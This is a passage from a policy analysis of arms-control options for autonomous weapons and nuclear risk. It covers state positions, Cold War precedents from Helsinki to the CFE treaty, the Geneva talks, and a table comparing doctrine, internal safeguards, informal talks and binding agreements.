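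India has called a binding instrument on autonomous weapons premature and prefers to keep discussing the subject in Geneva, where the main military powers are present. Pakistan has wanted binding rules on these weapons for more than a decade. India does accept some binding agreements with a nuclear rival, such as the one it signed with Pakistan in 2007 on reporting accidents with nuclear weapons.

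According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules in November. Several of these governments are American allies that buy or build similar weapons, so some of them would probably change their position if the United States did, but might not if only Russia did.

### First steps or substitutes?

Informal measures can grow into treaties. In the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, which was only politically binding, European states, the United States and Canada agreed to announce military exercises of more than 25,000 troops. In 1986 the same governments agreed in Stockholm to announce smaller exercises too and to accept inspections they could not refuse. In 1990 the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed a treaty that limited tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe. The end of the Cold War made the treaty possible, but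 officers on both sides had already learned to host inspectors under the earlier agreement.

The tactical weapons initiatives of 1991–92 have not led to a treaty. When the US Senate approved New START in 2010, it told the president to seek talks with Russia on tactical weapons, but the United States had already given up most of its own, so it had little left to trade.

In the Geneva talks, informal texts have taken the place of a treaty. In 2019 the expert group adopted eleven guiding principles, which the United States helped draft and has cited ever since. In 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for new consultations on autonomous weapons, but they were to last only two days (Klare 2024, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*). Both the principles and the consultations let governments say that work was under way.

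Abbott and Snidal say that soft law can be a stage toward hard law or an end in itself. The European case suggests that informal steps are more likely to lead to stronger agreements if they require officers to do something regularly. A working US–Chinese incident channel would produce habits and terms that a treaty could later adopt. Another statement on human control would produce neither, and might make a treaty seem less urgent.

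### The instruments compared

| | Doctrine | Internal safeguards | Informal talks and texts | Binding agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | One speech or report | Months for a rule, years for new equipment | One summit for a sentence, longer for a working channel | Under two years from first talks to entry into force for New START; over a decade without a treaty on autonomous weapons |
| Scope | Whatever the government chooses to mention | Any step, including warning software | Mostly the decision to use nuclear weapons | Whatever every party accepts, so far missiles and warheads but not warning software |
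| Checking | Outsiders judge from behaviour | The state's own inspectors | Whatever each side volunteers | Inspections and data, if the text provides for them |
| Durability | Until the next government or review | Decades for coded locks, much less for policies on AI | Sentences last, but meetings stop in bad periods | About 30 years for the ABM and INF treaties, with notice before withdrawal |
| Who is left out | Rivals, who have no say in the wording; Israel and North Korea have made no pledge | Everyone outside the state | India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, in talks among the P5 or between Washington and Beijing | Any state that refuses to join, which may include those that matter most |
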